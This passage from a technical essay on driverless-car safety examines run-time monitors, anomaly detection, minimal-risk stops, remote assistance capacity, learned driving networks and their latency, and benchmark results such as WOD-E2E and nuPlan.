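The proof treats each handler's model as a stochastic shortest path problem, which is an MDP where every step has a cost until the system reaches a goal. The best policy is certain to reach the goal if two conditions hold. Some policy must be certain to reach it, and any policy that might never reach it must have an infinite expected cost, so that the planner rejects it. The first condition holds because the car can always stop, and in the model a stopped car avoids every dead end and reaches its goal once the obstacle has gone. The second holds because a collision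 or an endless wait adds one unit of cost per step forever.

This argument holds only if every obstacle eventually leaves, but the paper describes static obstacles as permanent. The proof still works if the model gives the obstacle a small chance of leaving at each step. But if that chance is 0.1%, a car that relies on stopping waits an average of 1,000 steps.

The car's policy for a static obstacle is to pass at once. If passing had even a one-in-a-million chance of a collision, its expected cost would be infinite, and a planner that minimised expected cost would wait instead. The model therefore seems to treat an open lane as completely safe.

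The model also has no bad outcomes for a stopped car. For example, none of its forty states includes a fire truck, though Koopman counts blocking one as a safety incident even if nobody is hurt.

The system must also identify the obstacle, but its list of obstacle types has no entry for an unrecognised one. It therefore has only indirect reasons to call the driver, such as a belief spread over several types or a failed handler. A school bus that has stopped to let children off is large and still, so it could easily produce the 65% belief in a static obstacle in the example above. The static handler would then pass the bus.

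### Safety processes that run in parallel

The introspective car runs one process at a time. In 2022, Svegliato, Basich, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein proposed a safety metareasoning system that runs several at once. A task process works towards the goal, while each of several safety processes is responsible for one safety concern. The system tries to limit both the severity of safety concerns and the interference with the task. If the safety processes recommend different things, a conflict resolver decides between them.

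Suppose a rover is crossing loose sand towards shelter as a dust storm approaches. One safety process handles dust and another handles the risk of getting stuck. Each rates the severity of its hazard from 1 to 5 at every available speed. The resolver picks the speed with the lowest worst-case severity and uses interference to break ties. Both the ratings and this rule are invented for the example.

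| Speed | Severity, dust | Severity, getting stuck | Worse of the two | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Slow | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Normal | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The rover drives slowly, although the dust process alone would choose normal speed and the other would choose to stop. MODIA's rule of taking the most cautious recommendation would leave the rover in the storm, because the rule ranks the same action as most cautious in every situation.

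A new safety concern adds one process instead of multiplying the number of states, and the system can respond to several concerns at once. Svegliato and his co-authors demonstrated this approach on a simulated planetary rover. The simulation provides evidence only about balancing known hazards, because each safety process addresses a concern that the designers specified. If nobody specified a hazard, no process rates its severity, so it doesn't influence the resolver.

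### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

In run-time assurance, designers leave the main controller unchanged and add a monitor and a backup controller that replaces or adjusts unsafe commands. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016, when a student pilot fainted in a tight turn above Arizona. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system only had to calculate that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, so it did not need a model of a fainting pilot.

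The monitor is a strong reply to the claim that designers must anticipate every scenario, because it tests for an outcome that must not happen, and many different causes can lead to that outcome. It also treats the main controller as a black box, so engineers don't have to repeat the safety proof whenever they change the controller, and the proof gets no harder as the controller grows.

The monitor has to step in while the backup can still succeed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph. It hasn't hit the wall, but it is going to. They therefore distinguish the constraint set *C*_A, which contains every state that breaks no safety rule now, from a smaller safe set *C*_S, which the system never leaves while the backup is in control:

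$$x(t_0)\in C_S \;\Rightarrow\; x(t)\in C_S \ \text{ for all } t\ge t_0, \qquad C_S\subseteq C_A$$

For a car approaching a stationary object, the safe set has a simple form. If the distance is *d*, the speed *v*, the delay before braking τ and the deceleration *a*, the car is in the safe set when

$$d \ge v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 50 km/h, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 7 m/s², the limit is about 16.6 metres. The backup brakes at that distance and does not restrict the main controller at greater distances. The same formula applies to every object, including those no designer anticipated.

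But the formula is also a small hand-built model. On ice, where the deceleration might be only 2 m/s², a car that starts braking at 16.6 metres hits the object at about 42 km/h. Hobbs and colleagues warn that safety guarantees don't hold when the real system differs enough from its model. Designers can assume the worst friction they expect, but then the limit rises to 51 metres on every road, and the backup brakes constantly in city traffic.

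Other engineers have run into this trade-off. The French laboratory LAAS-CNRS develops SMOF, a method that automatically derives safety rules for monitors, and has applied it to robots for manufacturing, airport maintenance and feeding livestock. The laboratory's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* says that when SMOF finds no set of rules, the reason is often that it is hard to keep the robot free enough to do its work.

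Some requirements can't be expressed as a formula about distance. Waymo reported no collisions from its school-bus fault, so a monitor that prevented only collisions might never have intervened. The designers could add a rule about school buses, but they would then be listing scenarios again. Run-time assurance shortens the list of scenarios most when many causes lead to the same physical harm.

### Detecting an unlisted exception

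A distance monitor isn't enough in driving, where an object such as the construction worker's sign can be a hazard because of what it means. The system needs other evidence that its model no longer fits. *Trustworthy Autonomy Without Human Intervention in Uncertain Domains* (Ho, 2026) distinguishes failure classification, which recognises failures the system has seen before, from anomaly detection, which looks for departures from normal data. Because anomaly detection needs no examples of failure, it is the only one of the two that can respond to an unlisted exception.

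One method is to predict the next camera image and score how far the real one differs from it. Designers can set the score threshold for raising an alarm with a technique called conformal prediction. Suppose they record the highest score from each of 99 successful runs and set the threshold at the fifth-highest. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Five of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% per run.

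The method does not estimate the chance of missing a failure, because the designers set the threshold without examples of failures. If a hazard produces ordinary-looking images, its score will be ordinary too, and the detector can miss it. The 5% false-alarm rate also holds only while conditions stay the same, so a detector tuned in summer may raise alarms all day after the first snow.

Even a very low rate of false alarms can be too high if real surprises are rare. Suppose a car averages 25 mph and meets one real surprise per 10,000 miles, as in the heavy-tail example. That is one every 400 hours, or 1.44 million seconds. A detector that checks once a second and raises a false alarm on one check in 10,000 will raise 144 false alarms for every real surprise. If the car responds by slowing down a little, passengers may hardly notice. Braking hard each time would be dangerous, as Uber worried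 in Tempe.

A monitor can also watch the system's own behaviour. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents Sentinel, which checks whether a robot's actions are inconsistent from one moment to the next, or consistent but making no progress. It doesn't need a list of possible causes to do this. A similar check on Uber's software might have raised an alarm as it kept reclassifying the woman in Tempe. But this kind of check would miss a car that smoothly passes a school bus when it should stop, because the car's actions are consistent and it is making progress.

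Molnar (2024), in *Metareasoning Strategies to Correct Navigation Failures of Autonomous Ground Robots*, monitored a robot's progress for signs of planning failure. One monitor compared how far the robot had moved from a checkpoint with how far it could have moved. The responses included restarting the path planner and switching to another one. Molnar looked for combinations of monitor and response that brought the robot closer to its goal, and for those that made navigation worse. In simulations reported in *Using Metareasoning on a Mobile Ground Robot*, switching planners when the current one found no path made failures less frequent. Switching is useful if the planner is at fault, but a new planner using the same faulty map may well fail in the same way.

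*RoboMonitor* (2026) gives some of the clearest recent figures for failure detection and recovery together. Its system monitors a robot at work and starts a recovery routine when it detects a failure.

| | Sorting a toolbox, simulated | Packing reels, real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 40 | 40 |
| Failures that occurred | 12 | 18 |
| Failures detected | 11 | 15 |
| Failures recovered from | 11 | 13 |
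| False recoveries | 0 | 0 |
| Trials completed | 39 | 35 |

The miss rate was 8% in simulation and 17% on the real robot. These are good results, but the samples are small. The robot detected 15 of 18 failures, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 96%. There were no false recoveries in 40 trials, but the true rate could still be as high as 7% per trial. The designers had prepared the recovery routines in advance, so the trials don't test whether a robot can invent a response to a new kind of failure. Each check takes about 0.2 seconds, which matters little at a packing table, but a car at 50 km/h travels almost three metres in that time.

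After an alarm, a robot can try responses that take little time or effort before those that take more. In *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025), the robot moves on to the next recovery stage only if the anomaly persists. Pausing and retrying may repeat a false alarm, so the robot can also shift its position slightly to give the camera a different view, which may clear the alarm. This would need more care on a road, because a shift in view could also clear a true alarm, and the Cruise car in San Francisco did its worst damage by moving again after it had stopped.

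Ho has combined anomaly detection with failure classification on a four-legged robot. The next step, according to Ho, is to connect them to a planner that would choose how the robot recovers. Detecting a problem is therefore further advanced than deciding how to respond to it.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) proposes measuring a detector's delay from the start of the hazard, as determined by an outside judge, to the first alert that someone can act on. Uber's car gave no usable alert by that standard, because it warned the employee only about a fifth of a second before the crash. The paper also recommends tests with late alerts, faulty sensors and unavailable backup controllers. These tests matter because a situation that confuses the main system may also disable its safeguards.

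### Is it safe to stop?

When a driverless car can't continue, it usually makes a minimal-risk stop, which means stopping where and how the remaining risk should be low, such as at the side of the road with its hazard lights on. This approach is attractive because one response covers many situations, including ones nobody has listed.

When the Mars rover Curiosity detects certain irregularities, it enters a "safe mode" and waits for people on Earth to work out a new plan. *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein, 2015) calls a state live if the system can still reach its goal, with human help if necessary, and a dead end if it can't. A waiting rover stays in a live state as long as it keeps its battery charged and can communicate.

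Zilberstein calls a system strong if it always stays safe until help arrives, given a particular model of how people respond. This model should include delays and mistakes, and a strong system may have to override a person's action that would lead to a dead end. A system that is strong when its operators answer within a minute may therefore not be strong when they take an hour.

Curiosity can wait much longer than a car can because Mars has no traffic. A stopped car may be safe for hours on a quiet street but in danger within seconds in a motorway lane. *The Story of Resilience, Part 4*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, explains that risk depends on how often people are exposed to a hazard, how well they can control it and how severe the harm would be, all of which vary with the situation. The institute recommends a safety control that keeps the remaining risk below an acceptable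 limit as the situation changes. But the control needs information about the situation, and the car may have misinterpreted the situation, as Cruise's car did in San Francisco.

To prepare for problems before they occur, Zilberstein suggests that the planner first make sure the system stays in a live state and only then optimize how it reaches its goal. A car following this principle wouldn't enter a railway crossing until there was room on the far side. He hypothesizes that a fairly small plan can often cover safety completely, even if it doesn't cover every route to the goal.

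This is a promising answer to both limits of hand-built models. Many of the places where stopping is dangerous, such as level crossings, tunnels and fire station exits, are already on maps, and there are far fewer of them than there are reasons a car might need to stop. It would help less when the danger comes from something not on the map, such as an approaching ambulance or a person under the car.

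### Human assistance when many cars need it

In Svegliato and colleagues' test, each car has its own helper sitting inside, so helpers can't run short, but they have to be ready. A car at 50 km/h covers 111 metres during an 8-second handover. Zilberstein cites research on drivers who don't look across a curve 5 to 8 seconds before they reach it and then fail to slow down enough. If an exception needs a response before the helper is ready, the car has to keep itself safe in the meantime.

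Robotaxi companies instead share remote staff among many cars. This works well when the requests are independent. Suppose 3,000 cars each have the detector described above, which raises one false alarm per 10,000 seconds, and every alarm goes to a person who needs 30 seconds to answer it. The fleet then sends about 1,080 requests an hour, enough to keep nine people busy. The company would hire a few more to keep waiting times short.

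Now suppose a single cause, such as a power cut, makes all 3,000 cars request help within ten minutes. The company would need 150 people to keep up. With nine, the last car would wait more than two and a half hours. Waymo's cars had a milder version of this problem during the San Francisco blackout.

The introspective system can't currently represent this shortage, because the expected cost of asking for help depends only on the car's own state (the type of obstacle and how long the car has waited). The designers could add a state factor for queue length, so that cars ask less readily when the staff are overloaded. The cars would then make better use of the staff, but they would have to deal with more cases alone, including some they have no handler for.

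Svegliato and colleagues expect the car to rely less on people as designers add handlers. How quickly this happens depends on how many types of rare event there are and how often each occurs. In the earlier example with 100,000 types of surprise, handlers for the thousand types seen in the first 10 million miles would reduce requests about unfamiliar situations by only 1%. If the fleet also doubled, the company would need almost twice as many people to answer these requests.

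## Whether learned models remove the limits

The methods described so far all depend on something designers wrote in advance, whether a set of states, a list of road users or a set of handlers. A system that learns from data might avoid the limits this creates. To try this, developers can keep a hand-built model and learn its probabilities, train a neural network to drive without a written model, or have a language model write the planning model.

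### Learning only the probabilities

In the tall-van example, the designers guessed that the sensors would wrongly report "clear" for 10% of closed lanes, but in low sun the true figure was 30%. If the fleet logs 200 closed lanes in low sun and the sensors report "clear" for 60 of them, the estimate is 30%, with a standard error of about three percentage points. A car that uses this estimate correctly stays behind the van.

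However, this works only if the model has a state factor for low sun. Without one, the program averages over all conditions. If low sun accounts for 5% of the log and the error rate is 10% the rest of the time, the estimate is 11%, and the car still pulls out when the sun is low. More data won't help, because the designers left low sun out of the model's structure.

Rare events cause a different problem. A hazard with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 61% chance of being absent from 5,000 records, in which case simple counting gives it a probability of zero. Designers usually prevent this by adding a small amount to every count, but that amount is again a guess made by hand.

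Learned probabilities correct one of the four kinds of mismatch between the model and real driving, but they don't add scenarios to the model. They also don't shorten planning, because the model has as many states as before.

### Moving computation into training

A trained driving policy has no written list of states. The idea dates from 1989, when Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN used a neural network to steer from camera and laser images (Iberraken and Adouane, *Safety of autonomous vehicles*, 2023). In one version, called end-to-end driving, a single network turns camera images into a path or a steering command. Developers train it to imitate recorded drivers, or let it practise in a simulator that rewards good driving (reinforcement learning).

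With a learned model, most of the computation happens before the car sets off. Training may take weeks on many processors, but on the road the network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each output. A network trained on a thousand kinds of scene takes no longer to run than one of the same size trained on ten.

The complexity results still apply, though in a different form. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that an optimal policy for a POMDP most likely can't run in polynomial time and memory on the road, even after unlimited computation beforehand. A network small enough for a car will therefore be suboptimal for some POMDPs, and may make a bad decision even when it meets its deadline.

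Some recent networks have made decisions slower again. A vision-language-action model first writes a short explanation of the scene, for example that a construction barrier blocks the lane, and then produces a path that depends on this text. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that its model takes 99 milliseconds per decision on a workstation processor, including 70 to write the explanation. In *FlashDrive* (2026), Li, Liang and colleagues timed its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, and developed a faster way to run it. The distances below are for a car at 50 km/h.

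| Model | Computer | Time per decision | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison model without reasoning, NVIDIA's timing | workstation | 29 ms | 0.4 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA's timing | workstation | 99 ms | 1.4 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | workstation | 717 ms | 10 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with FlashDrive | workstation | 151 ms | 2.1 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Jetson Thor | 3,770 ms | 52 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with FlashDrive | Jetson Thor | 944 ms | 13 m |

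Jetson Thor is a compact computer for robots, so the last two rows probably better represent the hardware a vehicle could carry. Even with the improvements, a decision on Jetson Thor takes almost a second.

Li and colleagues also timed the released version of Alpamayo-R1, in a different set-up, and got 704 milliseconds, compared with the 99 NVIDIA had reported. NVIDIA's experiments mostly use two front cameras, while Li and colleagues process four camera views with four frames each. NVIDIA's text generation also ran about ten times as fast. The slower result suggests 99 milliseconds is a best case, though the two measurements may not be fully independent, because the name Zhijian Liu appears on both papers.

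By comparison, the online planner Vec-QMDP takes 65 milliseconds, including its prediction network. It starts from a list of detected objects rather than raw images, so the two times don't cover the same work. Still, a learned system doesn't necessarily decide faster than one that searches through possible futures.

Developers may be able to keep the benefit of the reasoning without the delay. *TacitVLA* (2026) describes a model that learns to write explanations but acts without waiting for the current one. In tests on robot arms and driving, it performed as well as a version that waits, with up to 3.4 times less delay.

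### What a network does with an unfamiliar scene

A trained policy has an advantage over a hand-built model because it outputs some action for any image. Engineers don't have to define a state for a worker holding a stop sign, because the network may have learned from recorded drivers that cars stay stopped while the sign faces them. It may also respond sensibly to an unfamiliar sign if the setting resembles ones it has seen.

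But the network also produces an answer when nothing in its training applies, and that answer may look just as confident. Whether the network covers a scenario depends on what its training data contain and how well it generalises from them.

NVIDIA used 80,000 hours of driving from more than 1,700 cities, which is about 2 million miles at 25 mph. In the heavy-tailed example with 100,000 types of surprise, this much driving would include about 200 types, or 0.2%. The network would have to handle the other 99.8% by analogy. Many of those may call for the same response as something familiar, as with the sofa and the mattress. The ones that call for a different response are the ones that matter, and nobody can identify them from the data.

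More data helps, but with diminishing returns. In *Alpamayo-R1*, NVIDIA trained a small version of its network on different numbers of video segments and measured how far its predicted paths were from the recorded ones. The error was 1.016 metres with 100,000 segments, 0.880 with 500,000, and 0.874 with 2 million. Each version was trained for the same number of steps, so longer training might have made better use of the larger sets. The error is also an average over all driving, so it would barely change if the network got much better at rare scenes.

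Developers can add situations that recordings lack. Iberraken and Adouane describe Waymo's ChauffeurNet, whose developers found that imitating good driving was not enough for complex scenes and altered recorded drives to create situations such as collisions for the network to learn from. This broadens the training data, but someone has to decide what to alter.

### Practising in a simulator

A simulator can produce far more driving practice than a fleet of real cars. GIGAFLOW learned to drive among simulated copies of itself, without any recordings from the benchmark on which researchers later tested it. Such interactions can produce situations that nobody planned, such as four cars that each wait for another, but they can't produce a flooded road unless the simulator includes water.

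Developers can also train the simulator on recorded data. A network predicts what the cameras will see, or how other drivers will respond, after each action the car takes. Designers then don't have to write rules for traffic, but the network has the same difficulty with situations missing from its recordings.

A learned simulator wouldn't remove the time limit either if a vehicle used it to plan on the road. If the simulator needed 10 milliseconds to predict one step, a planner that sampled 500 futures of eight steps each would need 40 seconds to run them one after another. Parallel processors would reduce this time, but it's easier to use the simulator during training, when there is no deadline.

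AlpaSim, the simulator NVIDIA used to test Alpamayo-R1, reconstructs recorded drives in three dimensions. It can compute new camera images when the car leaves the recorded path, but other road users keep to their recorded movements. To limit errors in the images, NVIDIA left out events in which the car strayed more than four metres from the original path, so a wide detour around an obstacle might not count.

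NVIDIA chose 75 difficult scenarios to compare Alpamayo-R1, which writes out its reasoning, with a network that had learned from the same drives but wrote no reasoning. The car left the road in 11% of scenarios with reasoning and 17% without. It came too close to another road user in 3% with reasoning and 4% without. The second difference, which NVIDIA describes as a 25% reduction, is less than one of the 75 scenarios and smaller than the stated uncertainty of two to three percentage points. NVIDIA also drove the model in a real car in city traffic "without human intervention", but does not report the mileage.

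In *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, Seo and Joa (2026) tested Alpamayo 1.5 in the same simulator. They noted that the written explanations of such models are often wrong, and they trained a small controller to adjust how strongly the text affects the path. Each test lasted ten seconds, and the car passed if it caused no collision and stayed on the road.

| Version of Alpamayo 1.5 | Scenes passed, of 300 | At-fault collisions |
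|---|---|---|
| Explanation removed | 243 | 21 |
| Original | 252 | 13 |
| Influence of the explanation adjusted | 262 | 7 |

The explanations seem to help on balance, even though many are wrong. Seo and Joa ran each scene only once, so part of the difference could be chance. The best version still failed 38 of 300 scenes.

Li and colleagues report much worse results for the original model on 100 other scenes, with a collision rate of 0.19 and an off-road rate of 0.41. A pass rate in simulation depends a great deal on which scenes the researchers choose and what they count as a failure, so a single rate is weak evidence about how a model would drive on a real road.

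### Waymo's collection of rare scenes

The best-known test of end-to-end driving in rare situations is Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which contains 4,021 short recordings of events such as animals on the road, cyclists losing control and workers directing traffic. To show how rare these events are, the team searched 6.4 million miles of driving. Automatic filters kept 0.1% of it, and human reviewers reduced that to 0.03% of the total.

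For each scene, raters score three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10. The test then compares the model's path with these three, both three and five seconds ahead. If a rated path has score *s*, the model earns

$$s \times 0.1^{\max(d-1,\,0)}$$

where *d* is the distance between the two paths divided by the allowed distance. For a car driving at 40 km/h or more, the allowance after three seconds is one metre sideways and four metres lengthwise. A model that is 1.3 metres to the side of a path rated 10 therefore earns about 5 at that moment. The model gets the best result it can from the three paths, averaged over the two moments, and never less than 4.

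Scores have risen slowly. In the 2025 challenge, a simple image network scored 7.54, and *Poutine* (2025), a vision-language model that writes its reasoning first, won with 7.99. *DriveMA* (2026) reports 8.08, and Seo and Joa reached 8.14 in October 2026, which they call the best published result.

The test scores don't establish that these models now drive as well as people in rare situations. Poutine's developers calculated that the recorded expert drives would score only 8.13, but that figure comes from a comparison separate from the official test. An early version of Poutine scored 8.12 in that comparison and 7.91 on the official test, so the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable.

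The average also hides bad failures, because the minimum score is 4, even for a path straight into an obstacle. A model whose acceptable paths averaged 8.5 could receive that minimum in about 8% of scenes and still score 8.14 overall. Models also do worse on the hardest scenes. The smaller version of DriveMA scored 8.06 overall, but 7.25 on scenes that Waymo's staff had chosen as especially challenging.

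Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that the test is open-loop. The model proposes a path but the car never follows it, because simulating the cameras realistically would take too much computation. An early mistake therefore can't lead the car into a worse position, the way it would on the road.

For the argument about unlisted scenarios, I think the way Waymo found the scenes matters most.

Staff wrote search criteria for most of the dataset's eleven categories, such as construction, cyclists and debris, and the 2,037 training scenes come from the same categories as the test scenes. A good score is therefore evidence that a network can handle new examples of known kinds of problems, but much weaker evidence that it can handle kinds nobody thought to search for.

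Developers can also train directly for the score. Poutine's final training stage used the score as the reward, which raised the result from 7.91 to 7.99. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that such training may fit a model to a test's thresholds, and that ratings do not replace tests in which the car's actions have consequences.

### Rules and networks on the same benchmark

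The nuPlan benchmark uses recorded city traffic and simulates the consequences of the car's actions. Researchers have long tried to beat PDM-Closed, a hand-built planner, on this benchmark. PDM-Closed combines five speeds with three lane positions, simulates the resulting 15 paths assuming that everyone else keeps a constant velocity, and picks the path with the best score. If the car is moving slowly and the planner predicts a collision within two seconds, it brakes.

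*CaRL* (2025) presents a network trained by reinforcement learning and calls it the first purely learned planner to beat PDM-Closed both when traffic reacts to the car and when traffic replays recorded movements. The other figures below come from *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026). The last column shows scores on interPlan, a set of 80 unusual scenes with hazards such as crashed cars and jaywalkers. All scores are out of 100.

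| Planner | Type | Traffic repeats the recording | Traffic reacts | Unusual scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | hand-built | 92.84 | 92.12 | 41.23 |
| FlowDrive | learned from recordings | 91.21 | 85.37 | 36.96 |
| CaRL | learned in simulation | 93.87 | 93.12 | – |
| FlowDrive* | learned, with added rules | 94.81 | 92.96 | 44.05 |
| Mosaic | FlowDrive* and PDM-Closed together | 95.56 | 94.18 | 54.10 |

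FlowDrive scores lower than the hand-built planner in the last column, where it should have its greatest advantage if learning from data solved the problem of unlisted scenarios. Both do badly there, and which does better depends on the scene. With the same safety check added to each, PDM-Closed scores 61 in medium-density traffic and FlowDrive* scores 41, but with a jaywalker PDM-Closed scores 54 and FlowDrive* scores 78. Each of these figures is based on only ten scenes.

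*SAH-Drive* (2025) shows that PDM-Closed waits behind an obstructing vehicle in construction and accident scenes because it can't change lanes. Designers can add lane changes to a planner. *RAD-LAD* (2026) argues that tests of rare scenes partly measure the choice to leave them out, and reports that a rule-based planner with more flexible routes does significantly better. This result supports hand-building in one sense, but the designers improved their planner after seeing where the old one failed.

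The benchmark may also favour rule-based planners. nuPlan's reactive traffic follows a standard car-following formula, and PDM-Closed extends that formula. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces this traffic with vehicles whose behaviour is learned from data. Rule-based planners then score lower, and learned planners score higher.

### Planning models written by a language model

A language model is trained on text describing far more situations than any design team could list. It could suggest situations for designers to add to a decision model, such as runway crossings, street parades or chairs that reserve parking spaces. It could also extend the decision model while the car is driving. When the car meets a worker with a sign, the language model could add a state factor for which way the sign faces, and a planner could then solve the extended model. Designers would not need to have anticipated the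 worker, as long as the language model identified what was relevant once the worker was there.

Researchers have tested the writing step mainly on simpler problems. In 2023, Lin Guan and colleagues had GPT-4 describe more than 40 actions in PDDL, a formal language for stating what each action requires and changes. After people and checking programs helped correct the mistakes, a conventional planner used the descriptions to solve 48 difficult tasks, many of them household chores. In 2025, Mengkang Hu and colleagues published *Text2World*, a test with hundreds of such descriptions. Even the best language model they tried had limited ability to write them. Newer models may well do better.

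Neither test involved hidden states, probabilities or traffic. McCarthy's qualification problem also remains, because a language model can list more of an action's requirements than a person would, but it can't list them all.

The time needed to write an addition is a problem on the road. Li and colleagues measured 56 tokens (word fragments) a second for Alpamayo 1.5. At that speed, a 300-token addition would take more than five seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 74 metres. With FlashDrive it would take just under one second. The planner then has to solve the larger model. A car that has already stopped safely would have time for this. For a car in moving traffic, it would make more sense to have the language model write its additions in advance, but then somebody or something once again has to anticipate the scenario.

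### Hand-built checks on learned planners

An engineer can read a rule about school buses and see that it requires the car to stay still, but a network has no such rule to read. Iberraken and Adouane cite this lack of transparency as the main reason the safety of learned driving is hard to guarantee.

Testing can partly make up for a network's lack of readable rules, but each scenario needs many tests. To be 95% confident that a network fails in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters with a stopped school bus, engineers need about 3,000 varied encounters without a failure. They would need as many again for flooded roads, and retraining the network might change its behaviour in both scenarios. But readable rules don't make a whole system easy to verify. Waymo's school-bus fault appeared when new prediction software began to interact with an existing priority.

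Designers can combine the two approaches by letting a network propose actions and a simple rule reject the dangerous ones. Mosaic does this with two planners, FlowDrive* and PDM-Closed, which each propose a path at every step. A shared check rejects any path that would cause a collision within two seconds if everyone else kept a constant velocity. The system then takes the better remaining path, or brakes hard if none remains.

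Le Large and colleagues ran it on 1,118 nuPlan scenes with reacting traffic, and removed parts to see what each contributed:

| System | At-fault collisions | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Each planner with its original check | 25 | 92.18 (PDM-Closed), 92.96 (FlowDrive*) |
| Both planners, no check | 40 | 92.82 |
| PDM-Closed with the shared check | 17 | 92.37 |
| FlowDrive* with the shared check | 15 | 93.37 |
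| Both planners with the shared check | 16 | 94.18 |

The hand-built check and its stronger braking account for the drop in collisions, since adding a second planner had no clear effect on collisions. The second planner did improve the driving. The check rejected both planners' proposals in only 0.12% of steps, so the car usually had an acceptable alternative to braking. In the scenes with crashed cars, each planner scored zero by itself, while the combination scored about 30. The combination averaged 2.0 seconds of computation per scene, compared with 1.7 for FlowDrive* alone.

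Another approach is to let the network choose among controllers built by engineers. Jamgochian (2024), in *Planning Under Uncertainty in Safety-Critical Systems*, trained such a network to imitate human drivers and restricted its choice using predictions of each controller's safety. In a simulator built from recorded traffic, the system drove more safely than other learned methods, especially in scenarios not used in training.

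Jamgochian also applied the idea to planning under a deadline. If every available controller keeps within the safety limits, the planner can stop searching at any moment and still have a safe action. This is a good answer to the claim that approximate planning can't restore safety in time, if such controllers exist and the model they rely on is correct.

Le Large and colleagues examined all 16 of Mosaic's remaining collisions and attributed 12 to faults in the benchmark, such as scenes that begin with an unavoidable crash. The other four came from noisy perception and from the path check's assumption that other road users keep a constant velocity. A learned model might predict a turning car's motion better, but engineers could no longer work out by hand which paths the check would reject.
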